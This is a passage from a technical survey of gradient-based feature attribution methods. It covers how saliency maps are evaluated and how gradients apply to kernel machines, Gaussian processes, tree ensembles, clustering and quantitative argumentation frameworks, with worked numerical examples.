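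Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, reproduced the worse-than-random result on three small image datasets and traced much of it to features with negative scores. Suppose 80 of 100 cats and 20 of 100 dogs in a dataset have pointed ears. A classifier treats the ears as evidence for "cat", so they score positively in photographs of cats and negatively in those of dogs. Removing the highest-scored features erases the ears from the cats and leaves them on the dogs. Dogs then make up 100% of the animals with visible pointed ears, up from 20%, so the retrained network learns to treat pointed ears as evidence for "dog".

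To address this, Cai and colleagues keep the highest-scored features, remove the rest, and briefly retrain only the network's last layer. If the explanation is good, the network should remain accurate. Integrated Gradients consistently did best on the three small datasets. Cai and colleagues had expected this on theoretical grounds and count the agreement as support for their test, which makes the result weaker as independent evidence for Integrated Gradients.

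The larger experiments are more informative because their results did not match the expectation. On a ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier, methods with a baseline generally did better than methods without one. But on a Swin transformer, another image network, Integrated Gradients did about as well as a random ranking. One suggested cause is cancellation, as in the function (x₁ − x₂)². Its output is 0 at (1, 1), and removing either input alone raises it to 1. But x₁ and x₂ are equal all along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the gradient is zero there and Integrated Gradients gives both inputs a score of 0.

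Adding noise to the points on the line, which combines Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, restored performance on the transformer. The cancellation in this example cannot explain why the noise helped, because the gradient of (x₁ − x₂)² is linear and its average over symmetric noise is still zero.

The plain gradient does worse in recent tests without retraining. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) reports insertion scores for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where higher is better. The plain gradient scored 0.467, SmoothGrad 0.626 and Grad-CAM 0.685. A random map scored 0.352, and a map that ranks the centre of the image highest scored 0.577. The plain gradient scored lower than this centre map, which uses neither the model nor the contents of the photograph, probably because photographers tend to put the object in the middle.

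The ranking of methods can also reverse between networks. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) compares methods on 1,000 ImageNet images with a score based on insertion and deletion. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM++, a later version of Grad-CAM, scored 0.502 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.313. On a vision transformer, Grad-CAM++ fell to 0.254 and Integrated Gradients rose to 0.456.

Retraining does not remove every bias either. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurry maps. ROAD is a test that needs less computation than ROAR and replaces removed pixels with values estimated from their neighbours. This bias may partly explain why Grad-CAM's coarse maps score well.

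### Recovering a known answer

Nobody knows exactly which pixels a network uses in a real photograph, so researchers also build datasets where they know what an explanation should highlight. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The background does not predict the class, so if the network has learned to ignore it, an explanation that highlights it is wrong.

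The weak point of this approach is that a trained network may not predict the labels the way the designer generated them. If two features are identical, for example, the network can use the one that played no part in generating the labels, and a correct explanation would then fail the test. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that synthetic answers are trustworthy only if researchers also build the model by hand, so that they know how it computes its output. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) raises the same objection to several earlier benchmarks for tabular data.

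The benchmark's designer must also decide what counts as a correct score. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses data with 20 features, of which 15 are pure noise in its linear task. For the other five, the correct score is proportional to

|w(x − mean)|,

where w is the feature's weight in the rule that generates the labels. Apart from the sign, this is the SHAP score of a linear model, so a plain gradient that recovered every weight exactly would still lose marks. As in the comparison of SHAP and the gradient on logistic regression, the definition of a correct score favours one kind of method before the experiment begins.

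The clearest positive results come from tasks that force the network to use a particular object. In the digit version of their experiment, Yona and Greenfeld added shapes to handwritten digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Each was 99% accurate, and the plain gradient highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. This shows that the gradient can find the relevant object in a simple image. However, the newer benchmarks don't produce an agreed ranking of methods, because they use different definitions of a correct score.

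### Stability under small changes

Two nearly identical images with the same prediction can have very different gradient maps. For example, the function sin(x₁) + 0.05 sin(100x₂), from the discussion of SmoothGrad, has output 0 and gradient (1, 5) at (0, 0). If x₂ rises by 0.0314, the output is again 0, but the gradient is (1, −5), so the score for x₂, the larger of the two in magnitude, has changed sign.

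The cause is curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. For a small step δ, the gradient changes by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) works this out for a single-layer model H(w·x), where H now stands for the outer function. The gradient is H′(w·x)w, so moving the input a distance d changes it by at most

(greatest value of |H″|) × ‖w‖² × d.

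For the logistic classifier with weights (2, −1), the maximum curvature is 0.096 and ‖w‖² is 5, so a step of 0.1 changes the gradient by at most 0.048. A ReLU has no such limit, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point. The smoothed ReLU described earlier has a curvature of at most β/4, so smoother networks have steadier maps. For Integrated Gradients, the limit also grows with the distance from the baseline.

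Someone who wants to mislead can also search for small input changes that alter the map and leave the prediction alone.

*Playing the Network Backward* measures the largest change in each map under small changes to the image, so lower values are better. On 200 images and ViT-B/16, averaging the gradient over noise, as SmoothGrad does, reduced this value from 1.290 to 0.597. On VGG-16, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* reports 0.923 for the plain gradient, 0.975 for Integrated Gradients and 0.378 for Grad-CAM++, where lower is also better. On ViT-B/16, however, Grad-CAM++ was less stable than Integrated Gradients, at 1.626 against 1.104.

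Training can reduce the problem in the network itself. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) proves, under assumptions about the training process, that a sufficiently large learning rate favours networks whose outputs have less curvature with respect to the input, so their gradients change less when the input changes.

Potyka and colleagues argued that instability in an explanation is not always an error, because the model itself may change abruptly. Stability alone also doesn't make an explanation useful, since a map that never changes is perfectly stable but explains nothing.

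### Do the maps help people?

In the most direct test, people see explanations and then predict what the model will do. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes such a study with 242 participants. The classifier had learned to distinguish huskies from wolves using a deliberately biased set of photographs. During a training phase of five examples, one group saw explanations, another saw none, and a third saw maps that highlighted visually striking regions without using the classifier. Each participant then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images.

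People shown the uninformative maps were worse at predicting the classifier's behaviour than people given no explanation. The randomisation test therefore matters in practice, because a method that acts like an edge detector could leave its users worse off than if they had no map. But the study used one classifier with a planted bias, so it provides weaker evidence about the ordinary mistakes of a well-trained network.

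*VisionLogic* (2025) also has participants predict a model's output, with a control group that sees no explanations. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants looked at maps for photographs that contained at least two objects and chose which class the model was focusing on. This measures whether people can read a map, but they might read a clear map correctly even if it misrepresents the model. None of the three tasks has people correct a model, so they don't show whether gradient maps help with debugging.

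### Where the tests disagree

*Playing the Network Backward* applied several tests to the same transformer, ViT-B/16, which makes the conflicts easy to see. The first column repeats the randomisation test, where values near zero are best. Pixel flipping is a deletion test over the first 20% of removals. Lower values are better for both pixel flipping and instability. The last column measures how much of the map falls on the object, so higher values are better. The γ-rule is a version of LRP that gives extra weight to positive contributions, and AttnLRP adapts LRP to transformers.

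| Method | Similarity after randomising | Pixel flipping | Instability | Score on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.003 | 8.08 | 1.290 | 0.411 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.010 | 7.02 | 0.597 | 0.517 |
| LRP, γ-rule | 0.027 | 6.64 | 0.300 | 0.644 |
| AttnLRP | 0.124 | 6.43 | 0.456 | 0.644 |
| LRP, αβ-rule | 0.454 | 6.97 | 0.166 | 0.509 |

The plain gradient has the best result on randomisation and the worst in every other column. The αβ-rule is the most stable and the least affected by randomising the trained weights, so its stability may come partly from depending on the image instead of the model. Guided backpropagation failed the original randomisation test, but Binder and colleagues found that it clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients when they blurred parts of the image.

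Of the two simplest methods, SmoothGrad is a safer choice than the plain gradient. It does better in removal tests and is more stable, but it takes more computation and responds less to randomising the top layers. Grad-CAM does well on both randomisation and insertion in convolutional networks, but the results for Grad-CAM++ suggest that this may not hold for transformers. Integrated Gradients gives the least consistent results. It passes the randomisation test only if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. It came first in the small experiments by Cai and colleagues but was close to random on their Swin transformer.

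Of the methods in the table, LRP with the γ-rule comes closest to doing well throughout. But when its maps from before and after randomisation are compared by their edges, their similarity is 0.234, against 0.041 for the plain gradient. Some benchmarks also count completeness as a test of faithfulness, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that complete methods pass this test trivially. Integrated Gradients would get a perfect score for completeness even on the Swin transformer, where its ranking of the pixels was almost useless.

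## How are trees, kernel machines and other non-neural models explained this way?

Kernel machines and Gaussian processes have smooth outputs whose derivatives have explicit formulas. The outputs of decision trees and tree ensembles change only in jumps, so their gradients are zero almost everywhere. Clustering methods and outlier detectors often output only a label, but many first compute distances, which have useful derivatives.

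### Kernel machines and regression

Baehrens and colleagues dealt only with classifiers and left regression, the prediction of a quantity such as a price, to future work. Regression is easier in one respect, because its output is not a probability that levels off near 1. The gradient is the change in the output per unit of input, such as dollars per square metre. But regression has no decision boundary, so the gradient shows only how to raise or lower the prediction.

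Social scientists soon had a regression method with this kind of explanation built in. Hainmueller and Hazlett, in *Kernel Regularized Least Squares*, proposed a model that places a bell-shaped function on each observation:

f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/σ²).

The weights c minimise the squared error plus a penalty that keeps the function smooth. The function has the same form as the mean score of the 2010 Gaussian process classifier, so the derivatives of the two also have the same form.

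A linear regression has one coefficient per feature, while kernel regularized least squares has one derivative per feature for every observation. *krls*, by Ferwerda, Hainmueller and Hazlett, describes software for the method and interprets these derivatives as marginal effects, the economists' term for the change in an outcome per unit of a variable. An online explainer titled *Kernel Regularized Least Squares* adds that the derivatives' standard errors can be computed in closed form.

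A training point's influence on the gradient depends on its distance from the case. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025), which extends Grad-CAM to networks with a support vector machine layer, measures a training point's effect by the length of the kernel's gradient. With σ² = 2, that length is r·exp(−r²/2) for a point at distance r. It is 0 at distance 0, peaks at 0.61 at distance 1, and falls to 0.03 at distance 3. The gradient is a poor guide to which examples led to a prediction, because a training point identical to the case has the largest kernel value but adds nothing to the gradient.

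### Gradients with error bars

Training a Gaussian process gives a distribution over functions. Each function has a slope at the case being explained, so the slope has a distribution too. Seitz turned this into an explanation method. Differentiation is linear, and linear operations on normally distributed quantities give normally distributed results, so in regression each partial derivative is normal. Its mean is the derivative of the mean prediction, and its variance comes from differentiating the kernel once with respect to each of its two arguments.

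For example, suppose we observe the value 0 at x = 0 and the value 1 at x = 1, without noise, and use the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2). Halfway between the observations, the slope has a mean of 1.12 and a standard deviation of 0.10. At x = 3, the mean is −0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.95, so there is about a one-in-three chance that the true slope is positive despite the negative mean. The mean is negative because the model returns to its default value away from the data. The same effect produced the odd arrows at the edge of the 2010 triangle example, and the large standard deviation shows that such arrows are unreliable. The standard deviation is itself only right if the kernel is, since a different kernel width would change both it and the mean.

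Seitz tested the approach on Boston house prices, using Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. On average, the number of rooms raised the predicted price most, and the share of lower-status residents reduced it most. The scores had low variances, but Seitz warned that these may be too low, because the approximation that lets Gaussian processes handle large datasets tends to underestimate uncertainty. The variances might still show which scores are less certain than others. For classifiers, Seitz approximated only the mean explanation, so those explanations have no error bars.

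Seitz replaced the integral in Integrated Gradients with a sum, expecting the exact calculation to be "tedious at best and impossible at worst". Butler, Feng and Djurić (2024), in *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes*, derived an exact formula for the scores in regression with the RBF kernel. They also proved that the scores follow a Gaussian process, and that the uncertainty of the scores generally grows with distance from the baseline.

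In a linear model, the uncertainty in a feature's score is proportional to the feature's distance from its baseline. If a weight is 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a feature 1 unit above its baseline scores 2 ± 0.5, and a feature 3 units above it scores 6 ± 1.5. The second error bar is three times as wide, but the evidence about the direction of the feature's effect is equally strong. A feature exactly at its baseline scores 0 with no uncertainty, even if its weight is very uncertain.

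Butler and colleagues applied the method to predictions of how long breast cancer patients would remain disease-free, with the average patient as the baseline. Of 30 measurements, only a few received large scores, and larger scores had wider error bars. As in the linear example, the wider bars don't mean that the larger scores are less trustworthy. The ratio of a score to its error bar is more informative than the bar's width alone.

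Other explanations can have error bars too. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) computes exact Shapley scores for Gaussian processes that sum separate functions of different groups of features. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) adds error bars to explanations of neural networks by drawing many plausible sets of weights and explaining each resulting network. Three such networks classified an electrical disturbance correctly, with similar confidence, but their explanations clearly differed. Drawing more networks reduces the sampling error, but not the error from approximating the distribution of weights.

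### Why trees have no useful gradient

A decision tree puts a case through a series of tests, such as "is x above 3?", until the case reaches a leaf with a fixed prediction. Baehrens and colleagues regarded single trees as the only existing classifiers that explained their individual decisions, since a reader can follow the tests. Following them is impractical for a random forest, which averages the predictions of many trees, or for a boosted ensemble, which adds up the predictions of trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones.

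Suppose a tree has a single split and outputs 0 below x = 3 and 1 above it. At x = 2.9 the derivative is 0, although increasing x by slightly more than 0.1 would change the output to 1. We can instead take a finite step h and divide the change in output by the change in x. A forward difference compares the outputs at x + h and x, and a centred difference compares those at x + h and x − h.

| Step h | Forward difference | Centred difference |
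|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

For a smooth function, these estimates approach the derivative as the step shrinks. In this example, the forward difference rises towards 10 as the step falls to 0.1, then drops to 0. No step size is the correct one, so the score depends on which one the user chooses.

Finite differences give less extreme slopes for large ensembles whose splits are spread out. Suppose 100 trees split at 2.01, 2.03 and so on up to 3.99, and each adds 0.01 to the output once x passes its split. From x = 2.9, steps of 0.02, 0.2 and 1 all give a slope of 0.5. Only steps smaller than the gaps between splits give erratic results. Finite differences can thus describe an ensemble's overall trend if the step is wide enough to cross several splits.

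### Choosing the step

Hechtlinger (2016), in *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient*, proposed explaining any predictive model, including regression models, by its partial derivatives, estimated with forward differences when no formula is available. He wrote that he could find no earlier use of them for interpretation, although the paper by Baehrens et al. had appeared six years before.

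His experiments used only neural networks. One network classified film reviews from the presence (1) or absence (0) of each word. A linear classifier built from the network's average derivatives agreed with it on 99.6% of 25,000 test reviews, so the network was almost linear and therefore easy to explain with gradients. A tree given the same features would be much harder to explain this way, because it would split each feature somewhere between 0 and 1, and a small step from either value would usually leave the output unchanged.

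*T-Explainer* (Ortigossa, Dias and colleagues, 2024) chooses the step automatically. It uses centred differences and searches for a step at which a linear estimate, starting from the output at x + h, comes close to the output at x. This works for smooth models, but not for the single split. Any step from 2.9 that reaches the split gives a slope of 1/(2h), so the linear estimate is always 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while the actual output is 0. Smaller steps give no error, but their slope is zero, and the program is designed to avoid such degenerate gradients, so no step meets both conditions. Ortigossa and colleagues acknowledge that gradient methods are inappropriate for trees, which their program does not yet fully support.

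A fixed step is faster but raises the same difficulty. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) explains a boosted-tree classifier that looks for malicious circuits hidden in chips. It raises each of five features by 0.01 and divides the change in probability by 0.01. This takes 0.16 milliseconds per explanation, compared with 1.10 for SHAP. However, a feature scores zero unless a split lies within 0.01 above its value. If one does, the division multiplies the jump by a hundred, so a jump of 0.02 in probability becomes a slope of 2. The speed is therefore useful only if 0.01 is a meaningful change in every feature.

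### Smoothing the jumps

Another remedy is to replace each split with an S-shaped curve. If 1/(1 + exp(−(x − 3)/τ)) replaces the jump at 3, the slope at 2.9 is 0.005 for τ = 0.01, 1.97 for τ = 0.1 and 0.50 for τ = 0.5. The slope now depends on the width τ, as it did on the step. The gradient is exact for the softened tree, but that tree may give different predictions from the original near its splits.

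Random noise also smooths a model, but the result depends on whether the slope is computed before or after smoothing. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at noisy copies of the case, which are all zero for a tree. C-LIME fits a straight line to the outputs at the noisy copies, so it detects the jump. With a standard deviation of 0.2, its slope at 2.9 approaches 1.76 as the number of copies grows. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the two methods agree for smooth models, but this result doesn't hold for trees.

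One can also fit a smooth surrogate to the whole model, such as the Parzen estimator in Baehrens et al. (2010), or smooth only the part being explained. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, describe an example of the second approach by Goldstein and colleagues, who vary one feature while holding the others fixed, smooth the resulting curve of predictions, and then differentiate it. All these remedies are suitable only if the user wants to ignore the jumps. This is reasonable if the jumps are accidents of training, but not if the threshold is itself the explanation, as when a credit model rejects everyone below a certain income.

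### Reporting a change instead of a rate

Scholbeck and colleagues recommend giving up derivatives for such models. Their forward marginal effect is simply

f(x + h) − f(x),

without dividing by the step. For the single split, raising x from 2.9 by 0.05 has an effect of 0, and raising it by 1 has an effect of 1. Both statements are exactly true and do not conflict, because each specifies the change it describes. The step can also change several features at once. For a category, such as a type of housing, the effect is the difference between the predictions for two categories.

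The size of the step then depends on the question being asked rather than on the method. A doctor, for instance, might ask about a weight gain of 5 kilograms. But large steps can produce unrealistic cases. In an example from the Boston data, Scholbeck and colleagues raise the average number of rooms from 6.54 to 7.54 and leave the other twelve features unchanged. If few real neighbourhoods have a similar combination of features, the model's prediction may be unreliable.

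A single difference also doesn't show how the prediction changes between the two points. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore add a measure of how closely the model follows a straight line between them. They also divide the cases into groups with similar effects and average within each group rather than over all cases. *fmeffects* (2023) provides software for this that needs only a trained model and some data. According to the paper, marginal effects have long been a mainstay in econometrics, psychology and medical research.

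### Shapley scores for trees

TreeSHAP, by Lundberg and colleagues, uses the structure of trees to compute exact Shapley scores quickly, without running the model on every subset of features. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, its running time grows in proportion to the number of trees and leaves and to the square of the depth. TreeSHAP has two versions, which treat missing features differently and can disagree when features are correlated.

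For example, a tree might output 1 only if two yes-or-no features are both 1, testing x₁ first and then x₂. In the training data, 40% of cases are (1, 1), 40% are (0, 0), and the two mixed combinations make up 10% each. For the case (1, 1), the output is 0.6 above average. The interventional version of TreeSHAP fills in missing features from the data independently of the known ones and gives (0.3, 0.3). When a test uses a missing feature, the path-dependent version follows both branches and weights each by the number of training cases that took it. It gives (0.45, 0.15), although the features play identical roles in the function. If the tree tested x₂ first, the scores would swap. TreeSHAP is exact, but its path-dependent scores can depend on the tree's layout as well as its predictions.

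*Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026) describes an exact method for comparing two cases in a boosted ensemble. For each tree, the method finds the test that separates the two cases and credits the feature tested there with the whole difference between their leaf values. The credits add up to the difference between the two outputs. In the tree above, the first test separates (1, 1) from (0, 0), so x₁ gets a credit of 1 and x₂ gets 0. But starting from (1, 1), changing either feature alone would lower the output from 1 to 0, so the method also reports the effect of changing each feature alone.

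Trees have a useful gradient if we differentiate with respect to whether a feature is known, rather than its value. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) gives each feature a number z between 0 (unknown) and 1 (known). At 0, the tree averages over both branches according to the training data, and at 1 it follows the case's own branch. Suppose a tree outputs 0 below a split at 3 and 1 above it, and 60% of training cases fall below. For x = 2.9, the output is then 0.4(1 − z), which has a derivative of −0.4. The derivative is negative because learning the value of x lowers the expected output from 0.4 to 0, not because raising x would lower the output. Averaging these gradients as all the z values rise together from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley scores. *TreeGrad-Ranker* instead uses the gradients to search for the features that matter most, because finding the best subset exactly is too hard in general.

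### A comparison on boosted trees

Ortigossa and colleagues compared T-Explainer with TreeSHAP and LIME on ensembles of 500 boosted trees. They used two artificial datasets of 1,000 cases each, one with 20 features and one with 4, two of which were pure noise. They changed each case slightly and measured how much its explanation changed, relative to the change in the input or in the model's output. The table gives the averages, and lower values mean more stable explanations.

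| Method | 4 features, input | 4 features, output | 20 features, input | 20 features, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Explainer | 111.4 | 38,904 | 29.0 | 35,596 |
| TreeSHAP | 38.0 | 8,226 | 37.8 | 64,204 |
| LIME | 200.4 | 86,050 | 143.6 | 350,000 |

TreeSHAP was the most stable method on the dataset with 4 features, and T-Explainer was the most stable on the one with 20. Ortigossa and colleagues attribute TreeSHAP's success on the 4-feature dataset to its deterministic calculation. But on the 20-feature dataset, both methods gave identical results when run repeatedly on the same case, so randomness can't explain why the order reversed. The number of features may not be the cause either, since there was only one ensemble per dataset.

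The experiment also does not show which scores are right. Ortigossa and colleagues tested whether the top-ranked features mattered to the prediction, but only for neural networks. The same test would have been more useful on the trees, because T-Explainer's slopes have no clear meaning for trees.

### Clusters and outliers

A clustering method groups cases without any labels. In k-means, for example, each case joins the group with the nearest centre. The group label changes in jumps, but we can differentiate the margin by which the nearest centre wins. For a case in group c, the margin is the smallest value, over all other groups k, of

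‖x − μₖ‖² − ‖x − μ_c‖²,

where μ is a group's centre. The squares of x cancel, leaving 2(μ_c − μₖ)·x plus a constant. The margin is therefore the output of a small neural network, with one linear unit for each rival centre and a second layer that takes the minimum.

Suppose the centres are at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 10), and the case is (1, 1). The margin over the second centre is 8 and over the third it is 80, so the overall margin is 8. Its gradient is (−8, 0). Moving the case one unit to the right puts it on the boundary, where the margin is zero. The vertical coordinate has no effect on the margin here. The gradient of the distance to the case's own centre gives both coordinates equal scores, so it would not show this.

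A simple outlier detector of similar form adds up the similarities exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²) between a case and the normal examples, and flags the case if the total is low. With normal examples at (0, 0) and (1, 0), the case (0, 3) has a total of 0.00017. The total's vertical derivative there is only −0.001, because the function is almost flat so far from the examples. The negative logarithm of the total ranks cases by how unusual they are in the same order, and its gradient, (−0.54, 6), correctly identifies the vertical coordinate as the main reason the case is unusual. This negative logarithm is also a network, whose first layer computes squared distances and whose second takes a soft minimum.

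Rewriting a function as a network does not change its gradient, but it provides the layers that methods such as LRP need to pass relevance back to the inputs. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) applies this approach to distance-based classifiers. It cites earlier work that used deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, to explain anomalies detected by models that learn only from normal cases. The rewriting works because these models compute smooth distances. An outlier detector built from trees does not, so its gradient would again be zero almost everywhere.

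## How does the gradient explain the conclusion of an argumentation framework?

An argumentation framework represents a debate as a graph of arguments that attack or support one another. Quantitative versions calculate how strong each argument is after accounting for the effects of the others. This strength changes gradually, unlike the output of a decision tree, so we can differentiate it to find which arguments a conclusion depends on.

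A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) consists of a set of arguments, the attacks and supports among them, and a base score between 0 and 1 for each argument. The base score is an argument's credibility on its own. A rule called a gradual semantics turns the base scores into strengths, which also lie between 0 and 1. The topic argument is the one whose strength we want to explain.

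One widely used rule is DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. It applies to acyclic graphs, in which no chain of attacks and supports leads back to its starting point. An argument with no attackers or supporters keeps its base score as its strength. For any other argument A, we first combine the strengths σ(X) of its attackers into one number,

a = 1 − Π(1 − σ(X)),

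and combine the strengths of its supporters into a number s in the same way. Two attackers of strength 0.5, for example, give a = 0.75. If τ is A's base score, its strength is then

- τ − τ(a − s) if a ≥ s, and
- τ + (1 − τ)(s − a) if a < s.

When attack is stronger than support, the argument loses a share of its base score. When support is stronger, it gains a share of the distance from its base score to 1. For example, if an argument has a base score of 0.2, an attacker of strength 0.3 and a supporter of strength 0.5, support is stronger by 0.2, so the argument's strength is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36.

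### From features to arguments

The recipe from the start of the report carries over directly. The strength of the topic argument replaces the class probability, and the base scores replace the features. The score of an argument B for the topic A is

∂σ(A)/∂τ(B).

In *Argument Attribution Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks (Technical Report)*, Yin, Potyka and Toni (2023) introduced these scores for DF-QuAD and described them as in the spirit of Baehrens and colleagues' method. Čyras, Kampik and Weng (2022) had already proposed the same derivative for any differentiable rule, in *Dispute Trees as Explanations in Quantitative (Bipolar) Argumentation*, as one of several ways to sort arguments into those for and against a topic. In *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026) differentiate the gap between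 the strengths of two topic arguments.

Base scores avoid two problems that features can cause. They all share one scale, so the ranking doesn't depend on a choice of units, as it can when a feature is measured in metres or centimetres. They are also continuous, so a small change is easy to interpret, for example as slightly less confidence in a witness. This interpretation is weaker if the base scores are only default values.

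### A thread of eight tweets

Yin and colleagues take their main example from earlier work by Neema Kotonya and Francesca Toni on detecting rumours. The topic, A, is the tweet "Up to 20 held hostage in Sydney Lindt Cafe siege". Software has labelled each of the seven replies as supporting or attacking the tweet it answers.

B supports A by expressing reasonable confidence that the tweet is right, and C supports A by agreeing and calling the news terrible. D attacks A by objecting that all reports give 13. E attacks B by dismissing it as nonsense, and F attacks D by calling its number ridiculous. G attacks F as unconvincing, and H attacks F by insulting its author.

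All eight tweets have a base score of 0.5. We calculate the strengths from the ends of the thread inwards:

1. C, E, G and H have no replies, so their strengths are 0.5.
2. F has two attackers with a combined strength of 0.75, so its own strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.125.
3. D's strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.4375.
4. B's strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
5. A's supporters combine to 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, and its one attacker has strength 0.4375. Support is ahead by 0.1875, so A's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1875 = 0.594.

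A strength above 0.5 counts as true news, so the framework accepts the tweet.

If C's base score rises by 0.01, the combined support rises by 0.01 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.0075, because B already provides some of it. A's strength rises by half of that, so C's score is 0.375. If D's base score rises by 0.01, its strength rises by 0.00875, because F reduces the increase by an eighth. A's strength falls by half of that, so D's score is −0.4375.

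| Reply | Role | Strength | Score for A | Change in A if the reply's base score is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | supports A | 0.5 | 0.375 | −0.188 |
| B | supports A | 0.25 | 0.125 | −0.063 |
| F | attacks D | 0.125 | 0.0625 | −0.031 |
| G | attacks F | 0.5 | −0.0625 | +0.031 |
| H | attacks F | 0.5 | −0.0625 | +0.031 |
| E | attacks B | 0.5 | −0.125 | +0.063 |
| D | attacks A | 0.4375 | −0.4375 | +0.219 |

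Kotonya and Toni's graph can already be explained in words, by saying that B and C support the tweet and F weakens D's attack on it. Yin and colleagues point out that such an explanation stays the same whatever the base scores are, and that it does not show how much each reply matters. C has the largest positive gradient score although it offers no evidence, and H's insult counts exactly as much as G's objection. These gradient scores describe the framework correctly, so a reader would have good reason to change its base scores.

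Adding up the scores does not explain why A ended above 0.5. Multiplying each reply's score by its base score and adding the products gives −0.0625, but the replies together raised A by 0.094. This is because each product describes a change in one reply while the others stay the same.

The table also leaves out A's own base score. The derivative with respect to that score is 1 − 0.1875 = 0.8125, almost twice the size of any reply's score, so the verdict depends most on the default value of 0.5 that the tweet had before anyone replied.

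### The chain rule along a path

If only one path leads from B to the topic, B's score is a product of simple factors. The first is the rate at which B's strength changes with its own base score, which is 1 − |a − s|, where a and s are the combined strengths of B's attackers and supporters. Each link on the path then contributes a factor

± k × Π(1 − σ(Z)).

The sign is minus for an attack and plus for a support. The product is over the other attackers Z if the link is an attack, and over the other supporters Z if it is a support. The number k is the base score of the argument at the receiving end of the link if attack outweighs support there, and 1 minus that base score if support outweighs attack.

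The path from G runs through F and D to A. G has no attackers or supporters, so the first factor is 1. The attack on F contributes a factor of −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25, where the second 0.5 comes from H, the other attacker. The attacks on D and A each contribute a factor of −0.5. The product is −0.0625, as in the table.

Apart from its sign, each factor is zero or positive. The score is therefore negative or zero when the number of attacks is odd, and positive or zero when it is even. F helps A because it attacks one of A's attackers, and G harms A because it attacks F.

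If any factor is zero, the score is zero. A factor is zero, for instance, when another attacker of the same argument already has strength 1, so one more attacker has no further effect.

### A film with unequal base scores

Because all the base scores in the thread are equal, ranking the replies by score or by score times base score gives the same order. The two rankings differ in Yin and colleagues' second example, which comes from a system that turns reviews of the film *The Post* into a QBAF. The film has a base score of 0.79 and a strength of 0.848. Acting and directing support it, writing attacks it, and two arguments about individual actors support acting.

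| Argument | Base score | Score | Change in the film's strength if the base score is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | 0.16 | 0.176 | −0.0282 |
| Second actor | 0.07 | 0.159 | −0.0111 |
| First actor | 0.05 | 0.156 | −0.0078 |
| Directing | 0.05 | 0.156 | −0.0078 |
| Writing | 0.02 | −0.210 | +0.0042 |

Writing has the largest score in magnitude but the smallest effect on the present result, because reviewers hardly complained about it. Further complaints about the writing would lower the result more than equally strong praise for the acting would raise it. The investment example had the same difference between the gradient and gradient times input.

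An argument whose base score is set to 0 can still affect the conclusion, unlike one that is removed. With a base score of 0, acting still has a strength of 0.117 because the two actors support it, and the film's strength falls by 0.028. Removing acting would also stop the actors from affecting the film, whose strength would then fall by 0.051.

### Testing the completeness claim

Yin and colleagues state several guarantees for arguments that a single path connects to the topic. One of them is completeness, which here concerns one argument at a time. It says that setting B's base score to 0 changes the topic's strength by exactly

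−τ(B) × (score of B).

For Integrated Gradients, by contrast, completeness meant that all the scores together add up to the change from the baseline.

The claim fails if lowering B's base score changes whether attack or support is stronger, as a calculation from the definitions shows. A topic with base score 0.2, an attacker at 0.3 and a supporter at 0.5 has strength 0.36. Support is stronger, so the supporter's score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Multiplying this score by the supporter's base score gives a predicted fall of 0.40 when that base score is lowered to 0, which would leave the topic with an impossible strength of −0.04. The strength actually falls by 0.22, to 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14.

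The slope is 0.8 only while support exceeds attack, so lowering the supporter from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces the topic's strength by 0.16. Below 0.3, attack exceeds support and the slope is 0.2, so lowering the supporter the rest of the way to 0 reduces the topic's strength by only another 0.06.

The same numbers contradict monotonicity, Yin and colleagues' guarantee that an argument with a larger product of score and base score has a larger effect. The attacker's score is −0.8, so its product has size 0.24, smaller than the supporter's 0.40. But setting the attacker's base score to 0 raises the strength by 0.24, while setting the supporter's to 0 lowers it by only 0.22.

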